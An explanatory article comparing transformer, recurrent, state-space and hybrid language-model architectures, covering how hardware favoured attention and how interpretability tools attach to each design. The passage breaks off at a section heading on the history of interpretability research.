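# Transformer dominance and the narrowing of alignment research to one architecture

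## How do transformers differ from recurrent, state-space and hybrid models?

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Its architecture is the fixed plan of which operations run, in what order, and what each passes to the next. The architecture is separate from the training data, the training method and the weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. The transformer has been the standard architecture for language models since 2017. When *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) proposed a rival, most large models for language, images and sound were transformers.

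AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend and to find out when they don't. Much of its work on language models developed around the transformer, including mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Other architectures include recurrent networks, which are older than the transformer, state-space models and linear attention, which are newer relatives of recurrent networks, and hybrids, which mix these with transformer parts. How much of alignment research applies to them depends first on what the architectures have in common and where they differ.

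### One token through a transformer layer

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for translation, using vectors of 512 numbers. Each vector then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it.

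Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) named this running vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. At any depth, it equals the token's starting vector plus everything that earlier layers have added. Information in it persists unless a later layer cancels it by adding its negative. Layers pass information to one another only through the residual stream, which is a large part of why interpretability researchers study it so much.

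Take the text "Anna left her passport in Oslo, so she flew back to" and follow the last token, "to", through one layer. The first half of the layer is attention. Three learned matrices turn the token's vector into a query, a key and a value. The query is a pattern to match against earlier positions, the key is what each position offers for matching, and the value is the content that a match passes on. Every earlier token has its own key and value. With $d$ for the number of entries in a query, the output at position $t$ is

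$$o_t=\sum_{i\le t} a_{ti}\,v_i,\qquad a_{ti}=\frac{\exp(q_t\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j\le t}\exp(q_t\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}$$

The dot product $q_t\cdot k_i$ is large when the query and the key point the same way. The softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their sum, which gives positive weights that add up to 1. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ stops the scores from growing with the number of dimensions in the vectors, because Vaswani and colleagues suspected that this growth would stall training. The sum runs only over positions up to $t$, because a model that predicts the next token must not have access to that token.

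If only three earlier positions matter, and their scaled scores are 3 for "Oslo" and 0 for both "Anna" and "passport", the weights are about 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045. The output is then mostly the value vector of "Oslo", so attention has carried information about a city to the position where one is needed.

A layer runs several such lookups side by side, called attention heads, each with its own three matrices. The original transformer had eight heads per layer, with 64-number queries, and Elhage and colleagues give 64 or 128 as common sizes. They describe a head's basic action as moving information from one token's residual stream to another's.

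The second half of the layer is a feed-forward network, which works on each position alone. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, sets the negative results to zero, and multiplies by a second matrix:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x)=\max(0,\;xW_1+b_1)\,W_2+b_2$$

In the original design, the middle step widened 512 numbers to 2,048. The layer adds the result to the residual stream, and the next layer starts. GPT-3, a large transformer from 2020, had 96 layers. After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector at "to" into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and "Oslo" should score high.

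Attention is the only step in a transformer that moves information between tokens. The alternative architectures replace that step and keep most of the rest.

### The price of looking everything up

A transformer generates text one token at a time. The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change as the text grows, so the software stores them in a KV cache instead of recomputing them. In a head with dimension 128, each token adds 256 numbers to the cache, 128 for its key and 128 for its value. At 100,000 tokens, the cache for that one head holds 25.6 million numbers. The model also compares each new query with every stored key, so the attention computation per token grows in proportion to the length of the text, and the total for the whole text grows with the square of its length.

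Developers have found several ways to shrink the cache without giving up attention, and Raschka describes the main ones in *A Visual Guide to Attention Variants in Modern LLMs*. Grouped-query attention lets several heads share one set of keys and values. Multi-head latent attention stores a compressed version of the keys and values and rebuilds what it needs. Sliding-window attention caps the cache by restricting each token to a fixed number of recent ones. A layer of this kind can't reach anything older, so models that use it usually keep some layers with full attention.

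### Memory of a fixed size

The older approach stores no list of past tokens at all. A classical recurrent network keeps one vector, the hidden state, and updates it as it reads each token. In a simple version the rule is

$$h_t=\tanh(W h_{t-1}+U x_t)$$

where $x_t$ is the current token's vector, $W$ and $U$ are learned matrices, and tanh squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1. The state has the same size after ten tokens as after a million. Everything the network can use later has to fit in it, and in early translation systems this was a real bottleneck: one network compressed the source sentence into a state, and a second had to write the translation from that summary. Attention began, as Raschka recounts, as an addition to those recurrent systems that let the second network refer back to the source words.

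Because of the tanh between steps, the network also cannot compute $h_{100}$ until it has finished $h_{99}$, which makes training slow on chips that work best when running many operations at once.

State-space models drop the nonlinear function from the recurrence:

$$h_t=A_t h_{t-1}+B_t x_t,\qquad y_t=C_t^\top h_t$$

Here $A_t$ sets how much of the old state the layer keeps, $B_t$ sets how the new token enters the state, and $C_t$ sets what the layer reads out. Two steps of the rule can now be written as one expression, $h_2=A_2A_1h_0+A_2B_1x_1+B_2x_2$. Because a computer can group matrix products in any way, training can process many positions in parallel. The nonlinear operations are now in the rest of the layer, outside the recurrence.

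The equations come from control theory, where they describe a system that changes continuously in time. A step size $\Delta$ turns the continuous version into one update per token. Earlier state-space models used the same $\Delta$, $B$ and $C$ for every token, so they gave a filler word the same weight as a name when updating the state. Gu and Dao's model, Mamba, makes all three depend on the current token, which they called selection. Each update in Mamba multiplies the old state by $\exp(\Delta_t A)$, with $A$ negative. If $A$ is −1, a step of 0.01 keeps 99% of the old state and adds very little of the new token, while a step of 3 keeps about 5% and adds the new token strongly.

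A walkthrough by Danielle and Paulo on the forum LessWrong gives the sizes for a Mamba model with 370 million parameters. The residual stream is 1,024 numbers wide. Each layer expands it to 2,048 channels, gives every channel its own state of 16 numbers, and projects the result back to 1,024. Each layer's recurrent state therefore holds 32,768 numbers, plus a small buffer for the last few tokens. Like a transformer, Mamba has a residual stream, but it also stores information in the recurrent state, and no transformer has a counterpart of that size and kind.

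### Attention without the list

Linear attention arrives at nearly the same place from the other direction. Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020), in *Transformers are RNNs*, asked what forces attention to keep every key, and the answer is the exponential in the softmax: no weight can be worked out until the query is known. They replaced it with a plain dot product, after passing queries and keys through a simple function that keeps the similarity positive. Leaving that function and the normalising term aside, the output can be regrouped:

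$$o_t=\sum_{i\le t} v_i\,(k_i^\top q_t)=\Big(\sum_{i\le t} v_i k_i^\top\Big)q_t$$

The bracket on the right doesn't contain the query, so the model can build it up as it reads:

$$S_t=S_{t-1}+v_t k_t^\top,\qquad o_t=S_t q_t$$

The state $S$ is a grid with one row for each entry of a value vector and one column for each entry of a key vector. At dimension 128 it holds 128 × 128 = 16,384 numbers, however long the text is. The KV cache of the same head is larger than this after 64 tokens, and about 1,560 times larger at 100,000 tokens.

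Mamba-2, the successor to Mamba, belongs to both families. It follows the rule $S_t=\alpha_t S_{t-1}+v_t k_t^\top$, with a decay $\alpha_t$ between 0 and 1. In *Mamba-3*, Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026) explain that $B$ corresponds to the key, $x$ to the value and $C$ to the query. Current designs differ mostly in how they update the matrix $S_t$.

### Erasing before writing

Editing matters because associations in the grid interfere. Suppose keys have two entries and values are single numbers. Writing 5 at key (1, 0) and 9 at key (0, 1) gives the state (5, 9), and reading with either key returns the right number. A third key has to overlap with the first two. Writing 4 at key (0.6, 0.8) changes the state to (7.4, 12.2), so reading with (1, 0) returns 7.4 instead of 5. With 128 dimensions, at most 128 keys can be at right angles to one another, and *Gated Delta Networks* (Yang, Kautz and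 Hatamizadeh, 2024) explains that collisions are unavoidable beyond that number.

Plain linear attention can't correct a fact either. If Anna's passport moves, and the new value for key (1, 0) is 2, the rule adds 2 to the stored 5 and later reads 7, which is neither the old value nor the new one. The delta rule first reads what the state holds at that key, then writes only the difference:

$$S_t=S_{t-1}+\beta_t\,(v_t-S_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^\top$$

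With $\beta_t=1$ and a key of length 1, it reads 5, computes 2 − 5 = −3 and adds that, leaving exactly 2. The value 9 at the other key does not change. With $\beta_t=0.5$, the stored value would move halfway, to 3.5.

This rule edits one association at a time, so it is slow to clear a state full of stale material, for instance when one document ends and another begins. Mamba-2 has the opposite weakness, since its decay fades every association equally. Yang and colleagues combined the two in the gated delta rule, which drives a layer called Gated DeltaNet:

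$$S_t=\alpha_t S_{t-1}\,(I-\beta_t k_t k_t^\top)+\beta_t v_t k_t^\top$$

The factor $\alpha_t$ shrinks the whole state, the bracket erases part of what remains at the current key, and the last term writes the new value there.

"Gated Delta Networks: Improving Mamba2 with Delta Rule" compares models of 1.3 billion parameters on finding one item hidden in a long text. On the easiest version, a pass-key in 8,000 tokens, the plain delta rule scored 98.8%, the gated delta rule 91.8% and Mamba-2 30.4%. On a harder version, a number in 4,000 tokens, the gated rule scored 92.2%, Mamba-2 56.2% and the plain rule 18.6%. The gated rule's score on the harder version fell to 29.6% at 8,000 tokens. A better update rule delays the point at which stored items interfere with one another, but does not remove it, because the state has a fixed size.

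In Gated DeltaNet's update rule, a single number $\beta_t$ controls both how much to erase and how much to write. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz, 2026) uses separate sets of gates for erasing and writing, and found the clearest gains on long-context retrieval, where many stored associations interfere with one another.

For a sense of scale in a full layer with many heads, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, worked out what different layers would store for a model of about 7 billion parameters:

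| Layer type | Numbers stored at about 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| Attention, 32 heads with separate keys and values | 268.4 million |
| Grouped-query attention, 8 sets of keys and values | 67.1 million |
| The same with a window of 4,096 tokens | 8.39 million |
| Gated DeltaNet, 30 heads | 0.55 million |

### What each design gains and loses

Full attention lets a transformer recall its context exactly. In *Repeat After Me*, Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) proved that a transformer with only two layers can copy strings of exponential length, and that no model with a fixed-size state can match this. A fixed-size state has a limited number of possible values, so once there are more possible strings than values, two different strings must produce the same state. They also tested pretrained language models, and the transformers were far better than the state-space models at copying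 and retrieving from their context.

That result is consistent with Gu and Dao's report that Mamba solves certain copying tasks at lengths beyond a million tokens, because those tasks only require a model to keep a few marked tokens and discard the filler. A selective state is good at this kind of filtering, but a model copying a phone book word for word has to keep every token.

Recurrent designs need only constant memory and a constant amount of computation per token. Some can also track state, which transformers lack the ability to do. State tracking means following something that changes step by step, such as the position of a piece in a game or the value of a variable in a program. The simplest case is parity, which is whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of 1s. A classical recurrent network can compute it by flipping a stored sign each time it reads a 1. Merrill and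 colleagues, drawing on earlier theory, note that transformers can't represent such tasks robustly, because the tasks need sequential steps and a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

Dropping the nonlinear function doesn't guarantee the ability, though. Mamba-2 also fails at parity, because a decay between 0 and 1 can shrink a stored number but never change its sign. Merrill and colleagues fixed this in their model by letting $\beta_t$ in the delta rule go up to 2. The bracket can then multiply what the state holds at the current key by as little as −1, which provides the sign change that parity needs. Lahoti and colleagues instead used complex numbers in Mamba-3, so that an update can rotate the state as well as shrink it. Mamba-3 almost perfectly solved arithmetic tasks on which Mamba-2 did no better than guessing.

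### Two ways to build a hybrid

Hybrid models combine attention, for exact recall, with recurrence, for efficiency. A sequential hybrid alternates layer types. Merrill and colleagues' model repeats a pattern of three Gated DeltaNet layers followed by one attention layer. A parallel hybrid puts both mechanisms inside one layer. In the version that Bae, Acun and colleagues studied in *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models* (2025), half of the heads run attention and half run Mamba-2 on the same input, and the layer combines the two outputs before adding the result to the residual stream.

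Bae and colleagues trained models of about 1 billion parameters on the same 60 billion tokens. With 8,000 tokens of context, the transformer's cache took 256 mebibytes of memory, compared with 43 for the sequential hybrid, 38 for the parallel hybrid and 13 for pure Mamba's state. After further training on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the two hybrids scored 51.7 and 51.0, nearly matching the transformer's 51.9, while pure Mamba scored 36.5. Attention layers worked best in the middle of the stack, and placing one at the very front hurt performance.

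Merrill and colleagues ran the comparison at a larger scale. In Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, they replaced the sliding-window layers, three quarters of the total, with Gated DeltaNet. The hybrid reached the same score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, with 49% fewer training tokens. On RULER, a test of long-context retrieval, the hybrid scored 76.9 and the transformer 70.9 at 64,000 tokens when both used the same method of extending the context, though the hybrid was slightly worse at 4,000. A few other settings also differed, so the two models were closely but not exactly matched. The researchers also proved that a hybrid can express some problems related to running code that neither attention nor Gated DeltaNet can express alone, so its advantages over a transformer are not limited to a smaller cache.

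It is less clear whether sequential or parallel hybrids are better. Bae and colleagues' parallel hybrid had the higher average accuracy. In *Understanding and Enhancing Mamba-Transformer Hybrids for Memory Recall and Language Modeling*, Lee, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds with sliding-window attention and found that sequential hybrids did better on short contexts and parallel ones on long contexts. They also compared the outputs of the attention and Mamba parts. These were similar in sequential hybrids, where each part processes the other's output, and differed more in parallel hybrids, especially in the early and middle layers. Working out which part of a hybrid does a given job is therefore a different problem for each kind.

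### Where the interpretability tools attach

Interpretability tools work on activations, the numbers a network computes while it runs, and each tool has to attach somewhere.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to detect some property from a model's activations, such as whether a statement is true. They usually apply it to the residual stream at a chosen layer. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that splits activations, usually from the residual stream or the outputs of feed-forward networks, into a large set of features. Only a few features are active at once, and researchers hope that people can interpret each one. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to the residual stream while the model runs, to push its behaviour one way, for example towards refusing requests. Mamba and hybrid models also have a residual stream, so researchers can in principle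 use all three tools on them without much change, but the tools don't ordinarily read or change the recurrent state directly.

The attention weights $a_{ti}$ also show, without any extra tool, which earlier positions a head drew on, and Vaswani and colleagues printed examples in 2017. Recurrent layers compute no such table as they generate text. For linear attention and Mamba-2, however, researchers can derive an equivalent table by expanding the update rule, which shows how much each earlier token contributes to the current output.

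Activation patching depends more than other tools on knowing where information travels. Researchers run a model on two inputs, copy an activation from one run into the other, and see whether the answer changes. They can patch the residual stream at one token, the output of one attention head, or a recurrent state. The Gradient's *Mamba Explained* describes a case where Mamba reads a passage with two names, one of them repeated, and has to supply the other name at the end. Patching showed that the information moved from the position of the repeated name to the final position through the hidden state, whereas in a transformer attention heads would have carried it.

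## Why did computing hardware favour the transformer?

The transformer became the standard partly because the chips that researchers train models on run its arithmetic far faster than a classical recurrent network's. It is the worse design if judged only by the work it does for each token, which grows as the text gets longer, while a recurrent model's stays fixed.

### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, coined the term for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. The losing idea looks like a failure, so researchers drop it, and the mistake can last for decades.

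Hooker's main example is neural networks. By the end of the 1980s researchers had backpropagation, which calculates how to adjust each weight, and had used it to train networks to recognise images. But the processors of the time carried out instructions largely one after another, and a neural network needs huge numbers of simple multiplications that can run in parallel. Graphics processing units (GPUs), developed for video games, can do this. Neural networks won wide acceptance only around 2012, once researchers were training them on GPUs. Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg of Google DeepMind recall on the blog Computer Architecture Today that in 2012 Google's DistBelief system used tens of thousands of ordinary processor cores, while AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep-learning boom, needed two GPUs.

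Software can also decide which research ideas win the hardware lottery. In the 1980s many AI researchers worked in LISP and Prolog, languages for manipulating symbols and logical rules that were of little use for building neural networks. Today an operation that lacks a fast, ready-made implementation may need weeks of specialist programming before researchers can test it fairly. Hooker's example is capsule networks, a design for image recognition whose operations ran badly on chips and software tuned for standard networks. Hooker also expected the problem to get worse, because specialised chips make it harder to depart from established approaches.

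The argument holds for the transformer only if hardware gave it an advantage and that advantage made it dominant. Researchers can measure the advantage, but showing that it made the transformer dominant is much harder, since nobody can rerun the years since 2017 on different chips.

### Training on all positions at once

The whole text is available during training, so a transformer can stack the vectors of, say, 2,048 tokens into a matrix with one row per token. One multiplication by a weight matrix produces every query, and another produces every key. Multiplying the queries by the keys then gives the attention score for every pair of positions. The software blanks out the scores for later positions, and the model makes all 2,048 next-token predictions in a single pass.

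A classical recurrent network makes the same number of predictions from the text, but it needs 2,048 sequential steps because each hidden state depends on the one before. This was Vaswani and colleagues' main objection to recurrence. A chip can compensate by processing many texts in parallel, but they pointed out that memory limits how many, and that this limit matters most when texts are long.

The available software also influenced the design of attention. An older version, additive attention, scored each pair of positions with a small neural network. Vaswani and colleagues noted that additive and dot-product attention have similar theoretical complexity, but they chose the dot product because it can use highly optimised matrix multiplication code, which makes it much faster in practice.

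"Attention Is All You Need" reported that its smaller model scored 27.3 on English-to-German translation using BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, against 24.6 for Google's earlier recurrent system. The paper estimated that training the smaller model took about a seventh as much computation. That estimate was based on training time and GPU speed, so it reflects how fully each model used its chips as well as how much arithmetic it needed.

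### Operations per byte

A chip has to fetch numbers from memory before it can compute with them, and fetching is often the slower part. A useful measure of a computation is therefore how many operations it does per byte moved.

Take two matrices with $n$ rows and $n$ columns, stored as 16-bit numbers of 2 bytes each. Each of the $n^2$ entries in the result takes $n$ multiplications and about $n$ additions, so the whole product takes about $2n^3$ operations. The chip reads two matrices and writes one, which moves $3n^2$ numbers, or $6n^2$ bytes. The ratio is

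$$\frac{2n^3}{6n^2}=\frac{n}{3}$$

With $n=4{,}096$ that is about 1,365 operations per byte. The ratio is high because the chip uses every number it fetches thousands of times.

In an elementwise state update, $h_t=a_t h_{t-1}+b_t$, each number in the state has its own $a_t$ and $b_t$. Updating each number takes one multiplication and one addition. The chip reads three numbers and writes one, a total of 8 bytes, so it does a quarter of an operation per byte. If it can keep the state in on-chip memory and fetch only $a_t$ and $b_t$, the ratio rises to half an operation per byte.

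Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin achieves 40 million times more compute in 10 years* reprints NVIDIA's specifications for its Rubin GPU, which list 4,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second and memory bandwidth of 22 trillion bytes per second. The chip must therefore do about 182 operations per byte to reach its peak. Multiplying square matrices reaches this ratio once they have about 545 rows. The elementwise update does a quarter of an operation per byte, so it can't exceed 5.5 trillion operations per second, about 0.14% of the peak.

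| Computation, 16-bit numbers | Operations per byte moved |
|---|---|
| Product of two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices | about 1,365 |
| Needed for a Rubin GPU to reach its peak | about 182 |
| One step of a classical recurrent network, 64 texts at once | at most 64 |
| One step of a classical recurrent network, one text | about 1 |
| Elementwise state update | 0.25 to 0.5 |

The classical recurrent network falls in between because its update multiplies a weight matrix by the hidden state. With one text, the chip uses each weight it fetches for one multiplication and one addition. With 64 texts, it uses each weight 64 times, still well short of 182.

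Arithmetic speed is an obstacle as well as memory. GPUs have dedicated circuits for matrix multiplication, which NVIDIA calls tensor cores, and run other arithmetic on slower circuits. According to *State Space Duality (Mamba-2) Part III*, a post by the developers of Mamba-2, NVIDIA's A100 does 312 trillion matrix operations per second in 16-bit numbers but only 19 trillion ordinary operations in 32-bit numbers. The later H100 does 989 trillion and 67 trillion. The matrix rate is about 15 times the ordinary rate on both chips. By the Rubin figures it is about 31 times, so the gap has roughly doubled.

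In *The Case for Co-Designing Model Architectures with Hardware*, Anthony, Hatef and colleagues (2024) found that matrix multiplication took 68.3% of run time in medium-sized transformers and 94.9% in large ones. By their formula, the attention lookup itself, which matches queries to keys and mixes the values, takes only about 8% of the operations in a model with a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide processing a text of 2,048 tokens. The rest come from the feed-forward network and the multiplications that produce queries, keys, values and outputs. A state-space model can have equivalents of nearly all of these.

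Replacing such a small part of the model can slow it down so much because some operations run far below the chip's peak speed. Suppose 1% of a model's operations are elementwise updates that pass through main memory, and the other 99% run at the Rubin chip's peak. The 1% would take about seven times as long as everything else. A replacement for attention therefore has to run well on the chip even if it does very little arithmetic.

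Attention doesn't fit the hardware perfectly either. Its softmax needs exponentials, which an H100 computes at a peak rate about 512 times lower than 8-bit matrix multiplication. The transformer's advantage is also mainly in training. When it generates text one token at a time, it too multiplies large matrices by single vectors. According to the Mamba-2 developers' introductory post on tridao.me, a lack of matrix multiplication is a serious handicap in training but not in generation.

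Researchers do not always design models to suit the hardware. Anthony and colleagues found that five later families of models had copied the shape of a GPT-3 variant with 2.7 billion parameters, although small changes to that shape would make training almost 20% faster. Researchers often copy settings to keep comparisons clean, which can make a poor choice the standard.

### How state-space models came to fit the chips

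Hardware constrained the design of state-space models from the start. Gu and Dao explain that early versions applied the same update to every token because this let the layer run as a convolution, which has fast implementations. Researchers had already tried special cases of updates that depend on the token, but the standard models avoided such updates for efficiency.

Mamba made the update depend on the token, so it could no longer use a convolution and uses a parallel scan instead. For example, to get the running totals of 2, 4, 6 and 8, first add to each number its left-hand neighbour, which gives 2, 6, 10, 14. Then add to each result the one two places to its left, which gives 2, 6, 12, 20. The additions within each round happen at the same time, so this takes two rounds instead of three additions in order, and 1,024 numbers would take 10 rounds instead of 1,023 additions. *SSM-RDU* (2025),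 which proposes a chip design for state-space models, puts the total work of this version at $N\log_2 N$ for $N$ numbers, which is more than adding them up in order. The same method works for Mamba's update because, with no tanh in between, two steps combine into one of the same form.

Gu and Dao also dealt with the memory problem. Their program expands the state only in the small, fast memory next to the processing units and never writes the expanded version to main memory. On an A100, it ran up to three times as fast as earlier methods. But it didn't use the tensor cores, so Mamba's developers typically had to limit the state to 16 numbers per channel.

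Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, removed that limit by rewriting the recurrence as matrix multiplications. Mamba-2 cuts the text into chunks. If $S_c$ is the state at the end of the previous chunk, the output at a later position $t$ splits into two parts:

$$o_t=(\alpha_t\cdots\alpha_{c+1})\,S_c\,q_t+\sum_{i=c+1}^{t}(\alpha_t\cdots\alpha_{i+1})\,(k_i\cdot q_t)\,v_i$$

The first part is the information carried over from earlier chunks, reduced by the decays since then. The second is a small attention table, without the softmax, that covers only the current chunk. The chip can compute both for all tokens in a chunk by multiplying matrices, and can work on the chunks in parallel. It has to compute only the states at the chunk boundaries in order, which takes 256 steps for 16,384 tokens in chunks of 64.

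The new method ran two to eight times as fast as Mamba's scan and allowed states at least eight times larger. It became faster than FlashAttention-2, a heavily optimised program for ordinary attention, at a sequence length of about 2,000 tokens, and was six times as fast at 16,000.

This counts against a strong version of the lottery argument. In about six months, and without a new chip, Dao and Gu went from Mamba, which ignored the tensor cores, to Mamba-2, which ran mostly on them. To do this, they had to restrict the model. Mamba lets each number in the state fade at its own rate, whereas in Mamba-2 all the numbers in a head share one rate. Dao and Gu describe this as a slight loss of expressive power in exchange for much faster training. In their tests, Mamba-2 predicted text better than Mamba for the same training time. Still, the hardware determined which changes were worth making,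 and it didn't help designs that can't be rewritten this way.

Software took longer to catch up. *State Space Duality (Mamba-2) Part IV* points out that by 2024 transformers had seven years of engineering behind them. When developers split Mamba across several GPUs, for example, the GPUs had to combine their results twice per layer, compared with once for a transformer, until Dao and Gu redesigned the layer so that once was enough. Engineers writing for PyTorch, the widely used machine-learning library, later merged the five GPU programs behind Mamba-2's core step into one, which made that step 1.5 to 2.5 times as fast.

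AI systems may now be reducing the time this kind of work takes. The Chinese company MiniMax reports that its M3 model spent about 24 hours improving a GPU program for matrix multiplication on its own, raising it from 7.6% to 71.3% of the chip's peak speed. MiniMax estimates that an experienced team would need one to two weeks to write such a program. Matrix multiplication is a familiar operation, though, so the example doesn't show how well M3 would do on less familiar ones.

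### Did attention win on quality?

Perhaps attention is simply better and would have won on any reasonable chip. There is good evidence that it is better at recall. Jelassi and colleagues trained models of about 160 million parameters to copy random strings of up to 300 letters. The transformers needed about 100 times fewer examples than the best model with a fixed-size state. The LSTM, the most widely used recurrent network before 2017, never learned the task at that length, although the largest one they managed to train had only about 40 million parameters.

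They also gave pretrained models a made-up phone book and asked for one person's number. Once the book had 70 or more entries, a transformer with 410 million parameters beat a Mamba model with 2.8 billion. Yet the Mamba models were slightly better than transformers of the same size at predicting ordinary text on average, which is the usual measure of a language model's quality, so that measure did not reveal the weakness.

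Limited storage only partly explains why Mamba models fail to copy some texts. Jelassi and colleagues estimate that a state of 1,000 32-bit numbers can hold at least 2,000 tokens, and that the larger Mamba models had enough room for the texts they failed to copy. The models seem not to have learned to store the texts in that space. When the researchers shuffled the words, which makes a text harder to compress, even the largest Mamba model copied no 300-token text correctly.

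Recurrent models do better when they are given the search target in advance. When the item to find came before the string instead of after it, fixed-state models handled much longer strings than they had trained on and beat two of the transformer variants. Jelassi and colleagues also cite earlier work in which LSTMs easily tracked a single stored bit through long sequences, while transformers could not do so reliably.

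The recall results explain why developers kept attention but not why they dropped recurrence, since the leading translation systems before 2017 already had both. Removing recurrence mainly improved speed. *Data Movement Is All You Need* (2020), a study of how to make transformers run faster, explains that removing the dependence on the previous element lets a model process the whole sequence at once.

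The transformer's quality is also hard to separate from the hardware it runs on. Attention recalls well because, as Gu and Dao put it, it does not compress the context at all, but this also means it needs a lot of computation. One attention head processing 100,000 tokens compares queries with keys about 5 billion times. Few developers would accept that much computation if hardware didn't multiply matrices so efficiently.

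### Why MiniMax went back to full attention

MiniMax has built large commercial models with both hybrid and full attention. Its earlier MiniMax-Text-01 mixed linear attention with full attention. M2, which has 229.9 billion parameters, uses full attention in all 62 layers.

Haohai Sun, who led M2's pretraining (the main stage of training on large amounts of text), explains the choice of full attention in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*. The hybrid had looked as good as full attention on the standard tests of the time, including MMLU and LongBench. At a larger scale, it was clearly worse at multi-hop reasoning, where a model has to connect several facts to reach an answer. The team built a test for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention, but they could not tell whether the match would hold at a still larger scale or whether the hybrid had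 other weaknesses they had not found.

Sun's other reasons are about infrastructure, and they fit the lottery argument closely. Many linear-attention designs spend their time moving data even during training, which is the operations-per-byte problem again. In theory linear attention becomes cheaper than full attention after a few thousand tokens, but getting there in a working service means solving several problems:

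- Linear attention is much more sensitive to low-precision numbers, which companies use to save memory.
- Servers save work by storing the processed beginning of a conversation and reusing it. A KV cache can be cut off at any token, but a recurrent state is reusable only from points where the server saved a copy.
- In speculative decoding, a fast draft model proposes several tokens and the main model checks them together. If it rejects some, a recurrent model has to restore an earlier state.

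Sun thinks all of these are solvable.

*The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), the technical report on the models, repeats that no efficient variant reliably matched the quality of full attention. But its tables compare full attention only with sliding-window hybrids, not with linear attention. On one retrieval test at 128,000 tokens, the sliding windows lowered the score from 90 to 72, but they made no difference on MMLU. After further training, the hybrid scored 50.2 on a benchmark of fixing real software bugs, compared with 54.7 for full attention, though it did better on some shorter tasks.

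The comparison also somewhat favours full attention, because MiniMax converted models already partly trained with it. Sun reports that the attention heads responsible for retrieval form early and that later training can hardly change them. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo hybrid, which had recurrent layers from the start, beat its transformer counterpart on retrieval at 64,000 tokens. But the hybrid is far smaller than M2, and MiniMax found its problem only when it scaled up.

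The blog post *MiniMax M2*, by a developer who has worked with linear attention in production, describes the decision as a judgement about readiness, not evidence of a basic flaw. That fits Sun's view that the benefits will emerge as texts get longer and growth in computing power slows. But this interpretation leaves out the reasoning deficit, which better infrastructure would not fix.

MiniMax made its next model, M3, more efficient but kept attention. M3 uses sparse attention, which selects the relevant blocks of the KV cache and computes attention only over those. With a million tokens of context, M3 needs a twentieth of its predecessor's computation per token, and MiniMax found that sparse attention matched full attention on most abilities. MiniMax also designed its sparse attention to suit the hardware, arranging the computation so that the chip reads each block once, from consecutive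 addresses.

### Betting every chip on matrix multiplication

In a 2025 post on Computer Architecture Today, Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg argued that the industry is taking a risk by building nearly all its AI chips around matrix multiplication. Researchers now recast problems as chains of matrix multiplications because those run fast, and chip makers respond with even more specialised chips. Nobody has shown that every part of intelligence reduces well to matrix multiplication. A method that doesn't may never get a fair test, because testing it properly would require a new chip, which costs too much to build for an unproven idea.

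They also doubt that faster multiplication is the best way forward. They cite a finding that doubling the computation reduces a model's prediction error by only about 5%. A single better algorithm for finding the nearest points in a dataset brought a speedup similar to the roughly 30,000-fold gain in hardware speed between the 1980s and 2020. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern about locking in transformers, and names text diffusion, which refines a whole passage in repeated steps, as a neglected alternative. Text diffusion is a weak example because most text diffusion models are built from transformer layers.

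Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg also present the opposing case. The computer scientist Rich Sutton has argued that the methods that improve most with more computation win, and neural networks have improved this way for years. If everyone uses similar chips, improvements add up and new ideas compete on more equal terms. Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg propose keeping the successful chips but making them more programmable. GPUs set a precedent, becoming useful for science and then for AI only after NVIDIA made graphics chips more general.

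Another reply is that the choice of operation was not a matter of luck. *GPUs vs brains hardware and architecture* (2023), written explicitly against Hooker's picture, argues that GPUs are the way they are for physical reasons. Memory takes up chip area that designers want for computation, so most of it has to be placed further away, and moving a number from there takes far more time and energy than multiplying it. This imbalance has grown. *Where will machine learning go after transformers on GPU?* (2024) estimates that computing power has doubled about every two years and memory speed about every seven. Over 14 years, that makes computation 128 times faster and memory only 4 times faster. An operation that reuses each number many times therefore has an advantage on any chip with separate memory.

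This explains well why matrix multiplication is efficient on such chips, but it doesn't show that computers have to be built this way. The 2023 essay, which by its own account overstates its case for effect, presents the brain as a working alternative. The brain keeps memory and computation in the same place, relies on sparse connections and recurrence, and runs on 10 to 20 watts. The essay describes hardware of this kind as a separate line of technology that engineers have explored much less.

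The physical argument favours any design that does many calculations with each number the chip fetches, not only the transformer. Mamba-2 now does this in training too. The argument is strongest against the classical recurrent network, which needs its whole weight matrix again at every step to update one hidden state.

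## How did alignment research come to study one architecture?

Researchers studied the internals of recurrent networks long before the transformer existed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, includes in the field's history a 1991 study by Jeffrey Elman, who traced how the hidden state of a small recurrent network changed as it read a sentence word by word. From 1992, other researchers converted trained recurrent networks into finite automata, which are diagrams of states and the transitions between them. Researchers later turned to image models and then to transformers, each time keeping some methods and abandoning others.

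### Fixed points, memory cells and curve detectors

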